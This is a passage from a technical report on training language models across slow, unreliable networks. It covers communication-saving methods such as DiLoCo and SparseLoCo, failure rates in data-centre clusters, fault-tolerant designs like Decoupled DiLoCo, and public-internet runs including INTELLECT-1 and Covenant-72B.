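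Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it is very sensitive to the starting figure, since using 1.6 instead of 1.5 gives about 8. Model size matters more. At 2.4 billion weights, the measured penalty for using eight nodes was a factor of about 1.3, which extrapolates to less than 4 at 10,000 nodes. At 35 million weights, it was about 2.2, which extrapolates to more than 30. The penalty was smaller for the larger model, but nobody has measured whether this trend continues to very large models.

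The shape of the curve is also a guess. Charles and colleagues tested four formulas on held-back data, and the simple power law predicted worst. The best formula put the number of nodes in the exponent of model size, N. It works well for up to eight nodes, but at 10,000 it makes the absurd prediction that larger models do worse than smaller ones. The tested range is too narrow to show what happens with a thousand times as many nodes.

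Using many more nodes may also cause trouble because the nodes share each batch. According to the same study, the best total batch size grows only as the number of nodes to the power 0.34. Going from 8 nodes to 10,000 would increase it about 11-fold, so each node's share would shrink about 110-fold. The local steps would then follow much noisier gradients than in any of the runs the formula is based on.

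### Synchronising in pieces while training continues

Local steps alone do not reduce communication enough for home connections. Charles and colleagues simulated a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and calculated the bandwidth at which its chips would spend half their time computing. Data parallelism needed 324 gigabits per second, and DiLoCo with 300 local steps between synchronisations needed 1.7. The lower figure is still 28 times the capacity of a 60-megabit-per-second upload line.

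In plain DiLoCo, every node also stops work during each synchronisation and sends the whole model's changes in one burst. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, spread out the traffic and let the nodes keep training. They made three changes:

- **Fragments.** They divided the model into groups of three layers and gave each group its own timetable. With two fragments and 100 local steps, for example, one would synchronise at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. A 24-layer model has eight fragments, so the largest burst is an eighth of the size.
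- **Overlap.** A node sends a fragment and carries on with its local steps. When the averaged result arrives, the node applies the outer update to the fragment's old weights, then takes the midpoint between the result and its own current weights. The midpoint preserves some of what the node learned while it waited.
- **Four-bit values.** Each number in the pseudo-gradient shrinks to a sign and three bits for its rough size. The nodes still add up the received numbers at full precision, so rounding errors do not build up during the sum.

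In the main test, the team trained a model with a billion weights on two nodes, using up to 250 billion tokens. That is up to 250 tokens per weight, far more than the usual 20 and closer to how companies train small models.

| Tokens | Data parallelism, loss | Streaming DiLoCo, 2 nodes | Streaming DiLoCo, 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
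| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

With two nodes, the results were as good as with data parallelism, and the nodes exchanged 400 times less data, or 1.1 terabytes instead of 441 in the shortest run. Synchronising less often reduced the data by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits for each number reduced it by a further factor of 4. The team estimates that this run would take under an hour on a 1-gigabit link, compared with 109 hours for data parallelism. At 4 billion weights, also with two nodes, the loss was 2.26, compared with 2.25 for data parallelism.

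The four-node runs did worse, though the gap narrowed with longer training. Batch size may explain part of the gap, because those runs doubled the total batch and took half as many steps.

Most of the runs overlapped by a single step. In a separate test of a model with 500 million weights, Douillard and colleagues found that overlaps of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but they advise stopping at five because longer overlaps save little more time. Splitting the model into fragments seems essential for tolerating these overlaps. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights that used a five-step overlap without fragments diverged after about 900 steps, and with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper it failed after about 500. This is probably because fragments change only a few layers at a time, whereas without them the whole model moves at once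 towards a result that is five steps old.

Splitting an exchange into fragments also lets overlap hide more of the waiting. INTELLECT-1 took 100 local steps in 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7 minutes. Overlapping that whole exchange with five local steps would hide just under two minutes of it and leave the nodes idle for about five minutes. If the nodes split the exchange into 16 fragments, the number in the Streaming DiLoCo design for a model of that size, each transfer would take about 26 seconds, or little more than one step, and the overlap would hide nearly all of the waiting.

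### Sending only the largest changes

Even in the four-bit format, a node sends a value for every weight. It can send much less data by sending only the largest entries of its pseudo-gradient, a method known as top-k selection. Douillard's team tried this for Streaming DiLoCo and found it significantly worse than lowering the precision. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suspected that the outer momentum was the cause, because it keeps repeating the few large changes that are sent until they outweigh everything else.

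Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the shared momentum. Each node instead keeps a private store, e, of the changes it has not yet sent, a technique called error feedback. In every round the node computes

a = 0.95 × e + Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is its new pseudo-gradient. It sends the k largest entries of a in rounded form, and whatever it did not send, including the rounding error, becomes the new e. All the nodes then subtract the average of what they received from the shared weights.

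If a node may send only one entry of a pseudo-gradient with the values 0.9, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, it sends the 0.9 and stores the rest. If the next pseudo-gradient is 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, the second entry now totals 0.585 and is the largest, so the node sends it. Small changes that keep pointing in the same direction therefore build up until they are sent.

This store has much the same effect as momentum. In a test with 512 million weights on eight nodes, DiLoCo's loss was 2.760 with outer momentum and 2.868 without it. When each node kept its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the entries after every round, as error feedback does, the loss was 2.761.

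SparseLoCo rounds the selected values heavily. It sorts them into four bins and sends two bits per value to identify the bin, along with a small table of each bin's average. Two bits gave a loss of 2.70, the same as full 32-bit numbers, but one bit gave a much worse loss of 4.79. Choosing the same number of values at random instead of by size also did worse, with a loss of 2.98.

Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-weight model trained on an open network, used this method. Lidin and colleagues report a compression factor of "more than 146×". The software cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 entries, and sends the largest 64 entries from each. Each entry sent takes 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² is 4,096, and 2 bits for its value, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per entry would take 131,072 bits, or 146.3 times as many.

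Most of those 14 bits give a number's position rather than its size. In theory the positions could take as little as 7.36 bits each, which would raise the factor to about 219, but Lidin's team found that encoding them so tightly slowed the software too much. Compared with 16-bit gradients, a common format in data centres, the factor is 73. Taking 30 local steps per round multiplies any of these factors by 30.

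In the simplest implementation of SparseLoCo, traffic per node grows with the number of nodes, while in a ring all-reduce it hardly changes. Different SparseLoCo nodes select different entries, so each node downloads every other node's message in full. With N nodes, each receives N − 1 compressed messages, compared with about two uncompressed ones in a ring. At 146-fold compression, each node downloads the same amount with either method at about 290 nodes, or at 73 if the ring uses 8-bit numbers, as INTELLECT-1 did. A very large open network would need some improvement, such as merging overlapping entries along the way, which Sarfi's team suggests.

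### How much quality the compression costs

Sarfi's team compared SparseLoCo with competing methods by training the 512-million-weight model on 10 billion tokens across eight nodes. SparseLoCo and DiLoCo both took 15 local steps per round. The last column shows the size of each node's message multiplied by the number of synchronisations.

| Method | Share of entries sent | Loss | Synchronisations | Total message size |
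|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2.69 | 2,445 | 2,500 GB |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.76 | 163 | 84 GB |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2.83 | 2,445 | 24 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.70 | 163 | 2.8 GB |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2.79 | 163 | 0.9 GB |

DeMo (decoupled momentum), from the start-up Nous Research, compresses the exchange but still synchronises at every step. Each node keeps its own momentum, rewrites it as a mixture of waves (the mathematics behind JPEG images) and sends only the strongest waves, while the weaker ones accumulate for later. In this test, DeMo did worse than SparseLoCo and needed 15 times as many exchanges, a serious drawback on links with long delays. Sarfi works for Covenant AI, which used SparseLoCo for its 72-billion-weight model, so it would be useful for DeMo's developers to run the same comparison.

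SparseLoCo nearly matches data parallelism only when rounds are short. With 50 local steps per round, its lowest loss on eight nodes was 2.78, against 2.69 for data parallelism and 2.81 for DiLoCo. That result required sending at least an eighth of the entries. Sending 64 out of 4,096, as Covenant-72B did, gave 2.89, worse than DiLoCo. Covenant-72B took 30 local steps per round, between the two tests, so its 146-fold compression may have reduced the model's quality. Sending more entries can also increase the loss. With 32 nodes, the loss was 2.88 when nodes sent 6% of the entries and 3.02 when they sent 25%, probably because the store of unsent changes emptied and no longer worked as momentum.

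The same experiments give the best available check on Epoch AI's extrapolation, because they go beyond eight nodes. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 with 8 nodes to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32. If loss depends on computation as in the Google study, going from 8 to 32 nodes was equivalent to cutting computation by a factor of about 2.3, whereas Epoch AI's rule predicts a factor of only 1.3. Sarfi and colleagues found SparseLoCo more tolerant of extra nodes at first, with a loss of 2.80 at 16 nodes, but its loss rose to 2.88 at 32.

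The gap in loss was again much smaller for a larger model. With 2 billion weights, 16 nodes and 50 local steps, the losses were 2.34 for data parallelism, 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.36 for SparseLoCo. DiLoCo's gap of 0.03 is a sixth of its gap for the smaller model with the same number of nodes. On this evidence, a large network training a small model wastes much of its computation, and the effect on a frontier-size model remains unknown.

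Epoch AI calculates that by combining these savings, sending 4-bit values instead of 8-bit ones and only a quarter of the entries, INTELLECT-1 could have trained a model eight times larger over the same links, and so used 64 times as much computation. This estimate omits the data needed to mark which entries a message contains. That takes about one extra bit per weight, as much as the values themselves, so the saving is closer to four-fold. By Epoch AI's reasoning, the gain in computation would then be about 16-fold.

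### Compressing what a pipeline sends

Every method described so far requires each node to train a full copy of the model. A volunteer with one gaming GPU can't do that for a large model, which is why Pluralis Research uses pipeline parallelism. Neither local steps nor error feedback can remove a pipeline's activation traffic. If a node omits part of a pseudo-gradient, it can send the rest in the next round, because the same weights still need the change. But activations are specific to the text being processed, so anything omitted is missing from the calculation in every later layer, and sending it with the next batch is too late.

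Pluralis's Protocol Models method designs the network so that its activations take less data to send. According to Epoch AI, the method confines each layer's activations to a small subspace and shrinks them by up to 100 times.

The principle takes only a little linear algebra. Suppose that a layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, but that these always have the form

x = U × c

where U is a fixed table of 4,096 rows and 41 columns that both nodes already hold, and c is a list of 41 numbers. The 4,096 numbers can vary in only 41 independent ways. The sender transmits c, and the receiver multiplies by U to recover x exactly. On the way back, the receiver needs to return only the gradient with respect to c, which is another 41 numbers. Traffic falls about 100-fold in both directions with no compression error at all.

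The drawback is that the model's layers can pass on only what fits into 41 dimensions. If useful information needs more, the model has to learn to do without it. The method transmits the layers' messages intact, whereas ordinary compression introduces errors into the messages of an unrestricted model. Training can adapt more easily to a fixed restriction than to errors that change from one message to the next.

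Sending the 50 megabytes that crossed each pipeline boundary in the small model described earlier takes 6.7 seconds over a 60-megabit-per-second line. Compressing the data 100-fold cuts this to 0.07 seconds, about the same as the latency of a typical internet link, so compressing further would gain little.

Pluralis has used the technique to train a model with 8 billion weights, similar in design to Meta's Llama, and another with 7.5 billion weights on a network of volunteers, so the restriction is workable at that size. The factor of 100 also makes it possible for a pipeline to use home connections, since the square-cube law alone favours only very wide layers.

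### Nodes that are equal and honest

In the DiLoCo and SparseLoCo comparisons, the researchers controlled every node. This was sensible, because random failures or cheating would have made the training methods hard to compare. But DiLoCo takes a simple average of the nodes' pseudo-gradients, which offers no defence against a false contribution. If one of eight nodes multiplies its pseudo-gradient by 100, it outweighs the other seven combined.

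Momentum prolongs the damage from a false contribution. With β = 0.9, a pseudo-gradient has only 19% of its total effect in the round it arrives, and the other 81% comes in later rounds. A network that detects a false contribution one round late would have to correct its stored momentum as well as its weights. SparseLoCo has no shared momentum to correct, though a dishonest node can still send false entries.

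A few of the experiments relaxed the assumption that all nodes are alike. In the 2023 test, each of the eight nodes trained on a different kind of text, and the final perplexity was 15.02, compared with 15.08 when the team shuffled the text evenly. The same team reported that training still worked when nodes became unavailable. For Streaming DiLoCo, Douillard's team let one of two nodes receive its updates later than the other, and delays of up to five steps hardly changed the loss.

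Five steps is enough slack for two data centres with slightly different chips. A home computer that runs at a tenth of the others' speed would fall 90 steps behind in a round of 100, and the rest would have to wait or go on without it. Google DeepMind (2026) has since developed Decoupled DiLoCo, which confines a hardware failure to the group of machines where it happens so the other groups can keep training.

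## What cluster logs and simulations show about slow and failed machines

Most of those experiments ran on nodes that never failed. In practice chips do fail, and data centres keep the best records of it. Their hardware is uniform, technicians replace bad parts, and one company controls both ends of every cable. A network of home computers is unlikely to be more reliable, so these logs give a rough minimum for how often its machines will fail or slow down.

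### How often a cluster fails

In ordinary lockstep training, one failed chip stops all the others. If chips fail independently, N chips together fail N times as often as one:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures per chip / number of chips

At one failure per chip per year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure every 3.5 minutes.

Chips in established clusters fail much less often than once a year. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That is one every three hours for the cluster, but only one every 5.8 years for each GPU. Meta's newest log, from a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, shows 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). *Robust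 LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the failures in two long jobs on 9,600 GPUs. New hardware is far less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025) records 5.52 disruptions a day on just over 1,600 recently installed chips.

| Job | Chips | Failures | Average time between failures per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 5.8 years |
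| Meta, newest log | about 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 9.5 years |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 94 in one month | 8 years |
| ByteDance, ordinary model | 9,600 | 155 in three months | 15 years |
| Newly installed chips | over 1,600 | 5.52 a day | 10 months |

The values in the last column come from working the formula backwards, assuming eight GPUs per server for Meta's newest log. The rows are only roughly comparable, since ByteDance's figures include bugs in the training code.

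Salpekar's team also sorted the 678 interruptions on 32,000 GPUs by cause. At a rate of 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, that many interruptions would occur in about ten weeks of training.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (high-bandwidth type) | 155 | 23% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | 122 | 18% |
| Timeouts while GPUs communicate | 61 | 9% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic units | 50 | 7% |
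| Software bugs | 48 | 7% |
| Maintenance | 42 | 6% |
| Operating-system faults | 39 | 6% |
| Reboots | 38 | 6% |
| Invalid or silently wrong numbers | 37 | 5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4% |
| Other | 20 | 3% |

Switches and cables caused few of the interruptions in ByteDance's records, but home connections would probably cause a larger share. The records cover the company's whole training platform over three months, with 778,135 jobs of all sizes and about 55,000 incidents. Errors reported by the GPU software made up 36% of the incidents. In another 17%, engineers had deliberately stopped the job to change its code or data.

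### What a failure costs

The basic protection against failures is a checkpoint, which stores the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training text. After a failure, the job reloads the last checkpoint and repeats everything since. If it saves every 30 minutes, each failure loses 15 minutes of work on average. With a failure every three hours, that alone wastes about 8% of the time.

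Saving more often reduces the work lost when a machine fails, but standard software pauses the GPUs during each save. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, each pause lasted 13 seconds. Wan's team cut it to 0.02 seconds by copying the data to other machines' memory while the GPUs computed, which made it practical to save after every step. ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready, such as four for a job on 1,024 machines. With these measures, the three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97%.

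Some failures take much longer to fix because nothing reports an error. *Mycroft* (2025) describes "gray failures", in which training halts without an obvious alert and chips sit idle until somebody notices. Hangs accounted for 10% of ByteDance's incidents, and engineers once needed more than an hour and a half to trace one by hand.

Restarting after a failure becomes a serious problem at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar's team found that opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took 10, training would get the remaining 8 minutes, or 44% of the time.

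The 18-minute figure is hard to reconcile with Meta's own log. At the log's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes and would spend 80% of its time training. Neither percentage accounts for the steps the cluster has to repeat from its last checkpoint.

An elastic system avoids a full restart by removing the failed part and continuing with fewer chips. Meta tested one on 98,000 GPUs in four buildings, divided into 12 replicas that each trained a full copy of the model. When engineers killed one replica, all training stalled for about three minutes, and then the other 11 continued. When the replica returned, the others lost another 100 seconds. The returning replica copied the current weights from a healthy one while the rest computed their gradients, and it contributed a gradient of zeros to the next all-reduce.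 It therefore received the same update as the others and ended the step with identical weights.

Meta estimates that its system would raise the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%, again with a failure every 18 minutes. This assumes that each failure stalls training for a total of three minutes. The measured stalls total nearly five minutes, which would give a share of about 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to a power-control feature and a bug and have since found fixes for both, but they had not repeated the test at full size. In smaller tests on 256 GPUs, models that repeatedly lost up to three replicas during training were about as good as models trained without failures.

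### Machines that are only slow

Slow machines can waste more time than broken ones. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from January to May 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. They timed every operation in a sample of steps, then calculated how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time.

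Stragglers slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10% and wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, but those jobs took three times as long as they should have. Far more often, engineers had divided the work unevenly. In 39% of cases the main cause was the last stage of the pipeline, which also calculates a probability for every possible next token. Uneven text lengths affected another 21%. A model's attention step compares every token with the others, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens.

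These delays look very different from the random stalls in the earlier calculations. In a slowed job, the typical step was as slow as the job's average, and nine out of ten steps were no more than 6% slower than that average. Local steps would even out the differences in text length, because different GPUs draw the long texts each time, but they would not help a badly divided pipeline. Lin and colleagues did not find that larger jobs were slowed more, perhaps because ByteDance's engineers watch those most closely. The study also found few delays from slow links, since the company had built its network with spare capacity.

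### Wrong numbers without an alarm

A chip can also keep running at full speed while producing wrong numbers, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long stress, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to such corruption, about one every nine days. It also reports that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini, though both figures cover only the cases that somebody noticed or could estimate.

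In Meta's newest log, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions due to invalid or silently wrong numbers. Finding the faulty server took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

Small hardware errors may go unnoticed. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits on one GPU while training two models with about 130 million weights. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the steps. Many of the errors caused a large jump in the loss that soon faded. The worst lasting damage came from errors in the numbers that determine how strongly each token attends to the others, and these barely moved the loss at the time. An operator watching the loss curve would therefore tend to miss the most harmful errors. The models were tiny, and the errors were far more frequent than in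 a healthy data centre, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much damage a frontier model would suffer.

ByteDance finds faulty machines by repeating the training job on small groups of them. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is bad. Engineers first run six groups of four neighbours, and the group 12 to 15 gives wrong results. They then regroup the machines by taking every sixth number, and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 belongs to both groups. The fault must appear both times, which an intermittent defect may not do. Nvidia's diagnostic software catches only about 70% of these faults in ByteDance's clusters, according to Wan and colleagues.

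Nobody in a network of strangers can take another participant's computer offline for a day of tests. In an all-reduce, a corrupted gradient reaches every copy of the model, just as a deliberately false one would.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: training without waiting for everyone

A failure does less harm if fewer machines depend on the one that failed. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo therefore divides the chips into groups called learners (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Each learner takes local steps, as in basic DiLoCo, but never waits for the others. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared version of the model and merges the learners' changes.

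Like Streaming DiLoCo, the system synchronises the model in fragments, here 24 of them, one at every step. For one fragment, the exchange works as follows:

1. After each local step, every learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received an update for that fragment.
2. The synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, has reported. In most of the tests the quorum was one.
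3. It then waits a little longer, for a grace window, so that more learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, works out how far each has moved from the shared version, and combines these changes.
5. It applies the outer optimiser and sends out the result. Each learner replaces its own version of the fragment with the new one and continues training.

The grace window is free as long as it fits into time that the learners spend computing anyway. The exchange may take two training steps, so the spare time is

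2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

If a step takes 10 seconds, reaching the quorum takes 3 and synchronisation takes 5, the synchroniser has 12 seconds to spare. It uses only part of this time, to leave a safety margin.

Learners that have done more work get more influence. The weight of each learner's change is

tokens × (tokens / steps)

If one learner takes 24 steps of a million tokens each and another, running at half speed, takes only 12, the slower learner gets half the weight of the first. A third learner that takes all 24 steps but has lost half its chips, and so processes only half a million tokens per step, gets a quarter. The formula discounts small batches twice because they give noisier gradients.

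Averaging also shrinks the update, because different learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel. The average of 16 changes is only about a quarter as long as each one. The team therefore averages lengths and directions separately for most of the model, which keeps the update roughly the same size however many learners take part.

The grace window mattered a great deal. In one test, eight learners used two generations of Google's chips, and the slowest was 18% behind the fastest before the team added further variation. The team measured goodput, the share of the cluster's allocated time spent on useful training steps.

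| Rule for merging | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the window, the synchroniser often merged work from only one learner, and the resulting model was clearly worse even though no chip had been idle.

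### What Google simulated

The team generated synthetic failure logs for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips, assuming each chip fails once a year on average. Each failure temporarily removed a whole block of chips, and the affected learner needed tens of seconds to reorganise. The table shows the resulting goodput.

| Chips | Time between failures | One learner, full restart | One elastic learner | 8 learners | 16 learners |
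|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Most of the gain comes from dividing the cluster. Sixteen learners sharing 2.4 million chips have 150,000 each, and their goodput of 86% is close to the 88% of a single elastic learner with 150,000 chips. The "zero global downtime" that the paper also reports means only that at least one learner was always training.

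To measure the effect on the model, the researchers replayed the artificial failures during real training runs, removing learners and shrinking batches at the recorded moments. These runs used only thousands of chips. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens by eight learners, scored 69.8 on text tests both without failures and with the failure rate simulated for 1.2 million chips. Ordinary data parallelism scored 70.1 without failures. A smaller model did slightly worse with 16 learners than with eight. The largest model in the comparison had 9 billion weights, so the quality results don't cover models anywhere near frontier size.

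One failure per chip-year is a pessimistic assumption for an established data centre, and is much closer to the failure rate recorded for newly installed hardware. At the rate in Meta's newest log, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have one failure about every two minutes, as often as 250,000 chips in Google's simulation. A single elastic learner would then reach a goodput of between 80% and 88%, instead of 40%.

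Home computers would be interrupted far more often than once a year. If each node disconnects once a day, a network of 1,000 loses one every 86 seconds, the same rate as 365,000 of the simulated chips. Independent learners should suit such a network well, provided that each node can hold the whole model. But Google trusts both the synchroniser and the learners. With a quorum of one, a single learner's changes can make up an entire update, and changes are weighted using token counts that the learners report themselves.

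### When a pipeline loses a node

Most home computers can't hold a whole large model, and splitting it into a pipeline makes failures more serious. In data parallelism, losing a node loses only its share of the batch. In a pipeline, the lost node may hold the only copy of certain layers, and the model can't run without them. If a pipeline has 32 stages with one node each, and each node is online 99% of the time, the whole pipeline works only 72% of the time. With three nodes per stage, it works more than 99.99% of the time, as long as the nodes fail independently.

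SWARM, the pipeline system of Ryabinin and colleagues, uses such spare copies. It has several workers for each stage instead of fixed chains of nodes, and separate programs called trainers pass data between the workers. A worker returns its results to a trainer, which sends them to an available worker in the next stage. If that worker disappears, the trainer sends the data to another one that holds the same layers.

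Pluralis built on this design for its volunteer run with 7.5 billion weights but had to change how work was assigned, as Snewin describes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. SWARM's trainers gave new workers priority in order to measure their speed quickly. In the live run, this sent too much work to slow computers that kept joining and leaving, which slowed the whole system. Pluralis moved newcomers to the back of the queue. Speeds varied widely, with an older T4 GPU needing roughly five times as long per batch as an RTX 3090 gaming card.

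Averaging gradients within a stage was harder to protect. In Pluralis's version of the all-reduce, each of three workers averages one third of the gradient and returns it to the others. If one drops out halfway, the group goes ahead with the two thirds that remain. Training continues, but the workers no longer make identical updates, and their weights drift apart. This happened constantly in the live run, where a worker sometimes averaged with only 10% of its peers.

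Retrying would have held up training too often, so Pluralis accepted the drift and corrected it later. After every fifth update, workers in the same stage averaged a small part of their weights directly. The system expelled any worker that failed two all-reduces in a row.

Before a returning worker can rejoin training, it has to download 2.4 gigabytes for each layer it hosts, which takes four minutes at 80 megabits per second. A node holding the full model would need about 90 gigabytes and two and a half hours, so workers can rejoin faster in a pipeline. Downloads could start only in the first tenth of a round, to keep them from competing with the all-reduce. A worker could join with weights up to five rounds old, but if it fell further behind during the download, it had to start again.

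The run lasted more than three weeks and processed 36 billion tokens, and its loss followed that of a centralised comparison run. This is good evidence that a pipeline can survive constant failures at this size. But the loss curve does not show how much computing time the failures wasted, and the run used only about five tokens per weight, a quarter of the usual 20.

### Crashed, slow or out of date

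When an expected message does not arrive, the other nodes cannot at first tell whether the sender has crashed or is only slow, so they can only set a time limit. Meta's elastic system waits 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, before it treats a replica as failed. Delays vary much more on home connections, so a short limit would expel many nodes that were only slow, while a long one would leave the rest waiting for nodes that had failed. Systems that send less work to slow nodes, or merge whatever has arrived, depend less on getting this limit right.

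Stale work is harder to spot because the message does arrive. A worker that missed the last update may return a gradient of the right size and format but calculated from old weights. A step counter attached to each message lets the receiver discard or discount such work, if the sender reports the count correctly. A worker can also send stale work deliberately. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists this threat to pipelines as a "delay attack", in which a worker sends results from several steps earlier instead of new ones. These results come from real training, so they look far more plausible than random numbers, and an honest worker with a poor connection might send much the same.

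## What training runs over the public internet have achieved

Pluralis's volunteer run is one of a handful of runs that have trained language models over the public internet. These runs had to cope with real connections and breakdowns, and some with strangers who joined for money. In 2021, Diskin and colleagues trained a small language model with 40 volunteers, as they describe in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*. They used a software library called HiveMind, which Pluralis later took as the starting point for its own system, according to Snewin.

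The table compares four pre-training runs, which train a model from scratch. The computation figures are estimates based on a common rule of six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A dash means the developers reported no figure.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Pluralis volunteer run | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 40 billion | 7.5 billion | 72.7 billion |
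| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion so far, 20 trillion planned | 36 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| Computation (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 3 × 10²³ so far | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²³ |
| Hardware per node | 8 H100s | one multi-GPU server | consumer GPUs | 8 B200s or more |
| Nodes | up to 14 | – | 303 participants in all | up to 20 per round |
| Entry | approved | approved | open, through a gatekeeper | open |
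| Utilisation | 83% | – | – | 94.5% |

Lidin and colleagues called Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind as of March 2026. It used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 and 300 times as much as the Pluralis run.

### INTELLECT-1: fourteen servers on three continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in the autumn of 2024, on servers lent by 30 companies and individuals. The run used a fairly plain version of DiLoCo (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Each round's 100 local steps took 38 minutes wherever the nodes were, but the time needed to synchronise the nodes depended heavily on the distance between them.

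| Location of the nodes | Median synchronisation | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| North America, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Other estimates of the global figure run from 79% to 84%, depending on whether the synchronisation took 7, 8 or 10 minutes.

Latency explains almost none of the difference. A ring of 14 nodes needs 26 hops, which take about 5 seconds in total even at 200 milliseconds each. Bandwidth explains the rest. At 8 bits per weight, each node had to send roughly 150 gigabits per synchronisation, so the global ring was moving data at about 300 megabits per second. Jaghouar and colleagues report a higher maximum bandwidth between nodes, of 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second. They attribute part of the shortfall to the virtual private network that joined the servers, which became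 a bottleneck between continents.

Fast links also slowed without warning. A ring can exchange data only as fast as its slowest link allows, so the team ran a program that kept measuring the bandwidth between nodes and rearranging the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. Even so, some global exchanges took twice as long as the median.

Churn caused longer stoppages. A new node joined every few days, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. The team had tried continuing training during the download, which worked but was followed by small jumps in the loss, so they chose pausing as the safer method. Once, 4 of the 12 nodes dropped out together, training became unstable, and the team went back to a checkpoint.

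The 83% accounts only for time lost to communication between nodes, so it leaves all of this out. Training was about 80% complete at step 74,700, which implies roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. With 38 minutes of computing and 8 of synchronising each, those rounds would take about 30 days, but the run lasted 42. Newcomers, restarts and other interruptions presumably account for the other 12 days. If so, the nodes were computing for only about 60% of the run.

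INTELLECT-1 performed respectably for the amount of computation used to train it. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 35.1% for Meta's first Llama model with 7 billion weights, which was trained on the same amount of text. Llama 2 7B, trained on twice as much text, scored 45.3%. Epoch AI places INTELLECT-1 level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from about the same time that used a similar amount of computation. This suggests the slow links did little damage to INTELLECT-1, although the two models differ in too many other ways to measure the damage.

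### Consilience: synchronising at every step

In Nous Research's Consilience run, nodes exchange updates at every step. They use a successor to DeMo, a method that sends only the strongest frequency components of each node's momentum. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes two further savings. Nodes send only the sign of each selected component, which makes messages more than three times smaller, and they start the next step while updates from the last one are still arriving. A smart contract on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and assigns the training data. Nodes join and leave between blocks of, for example, 500 steps.

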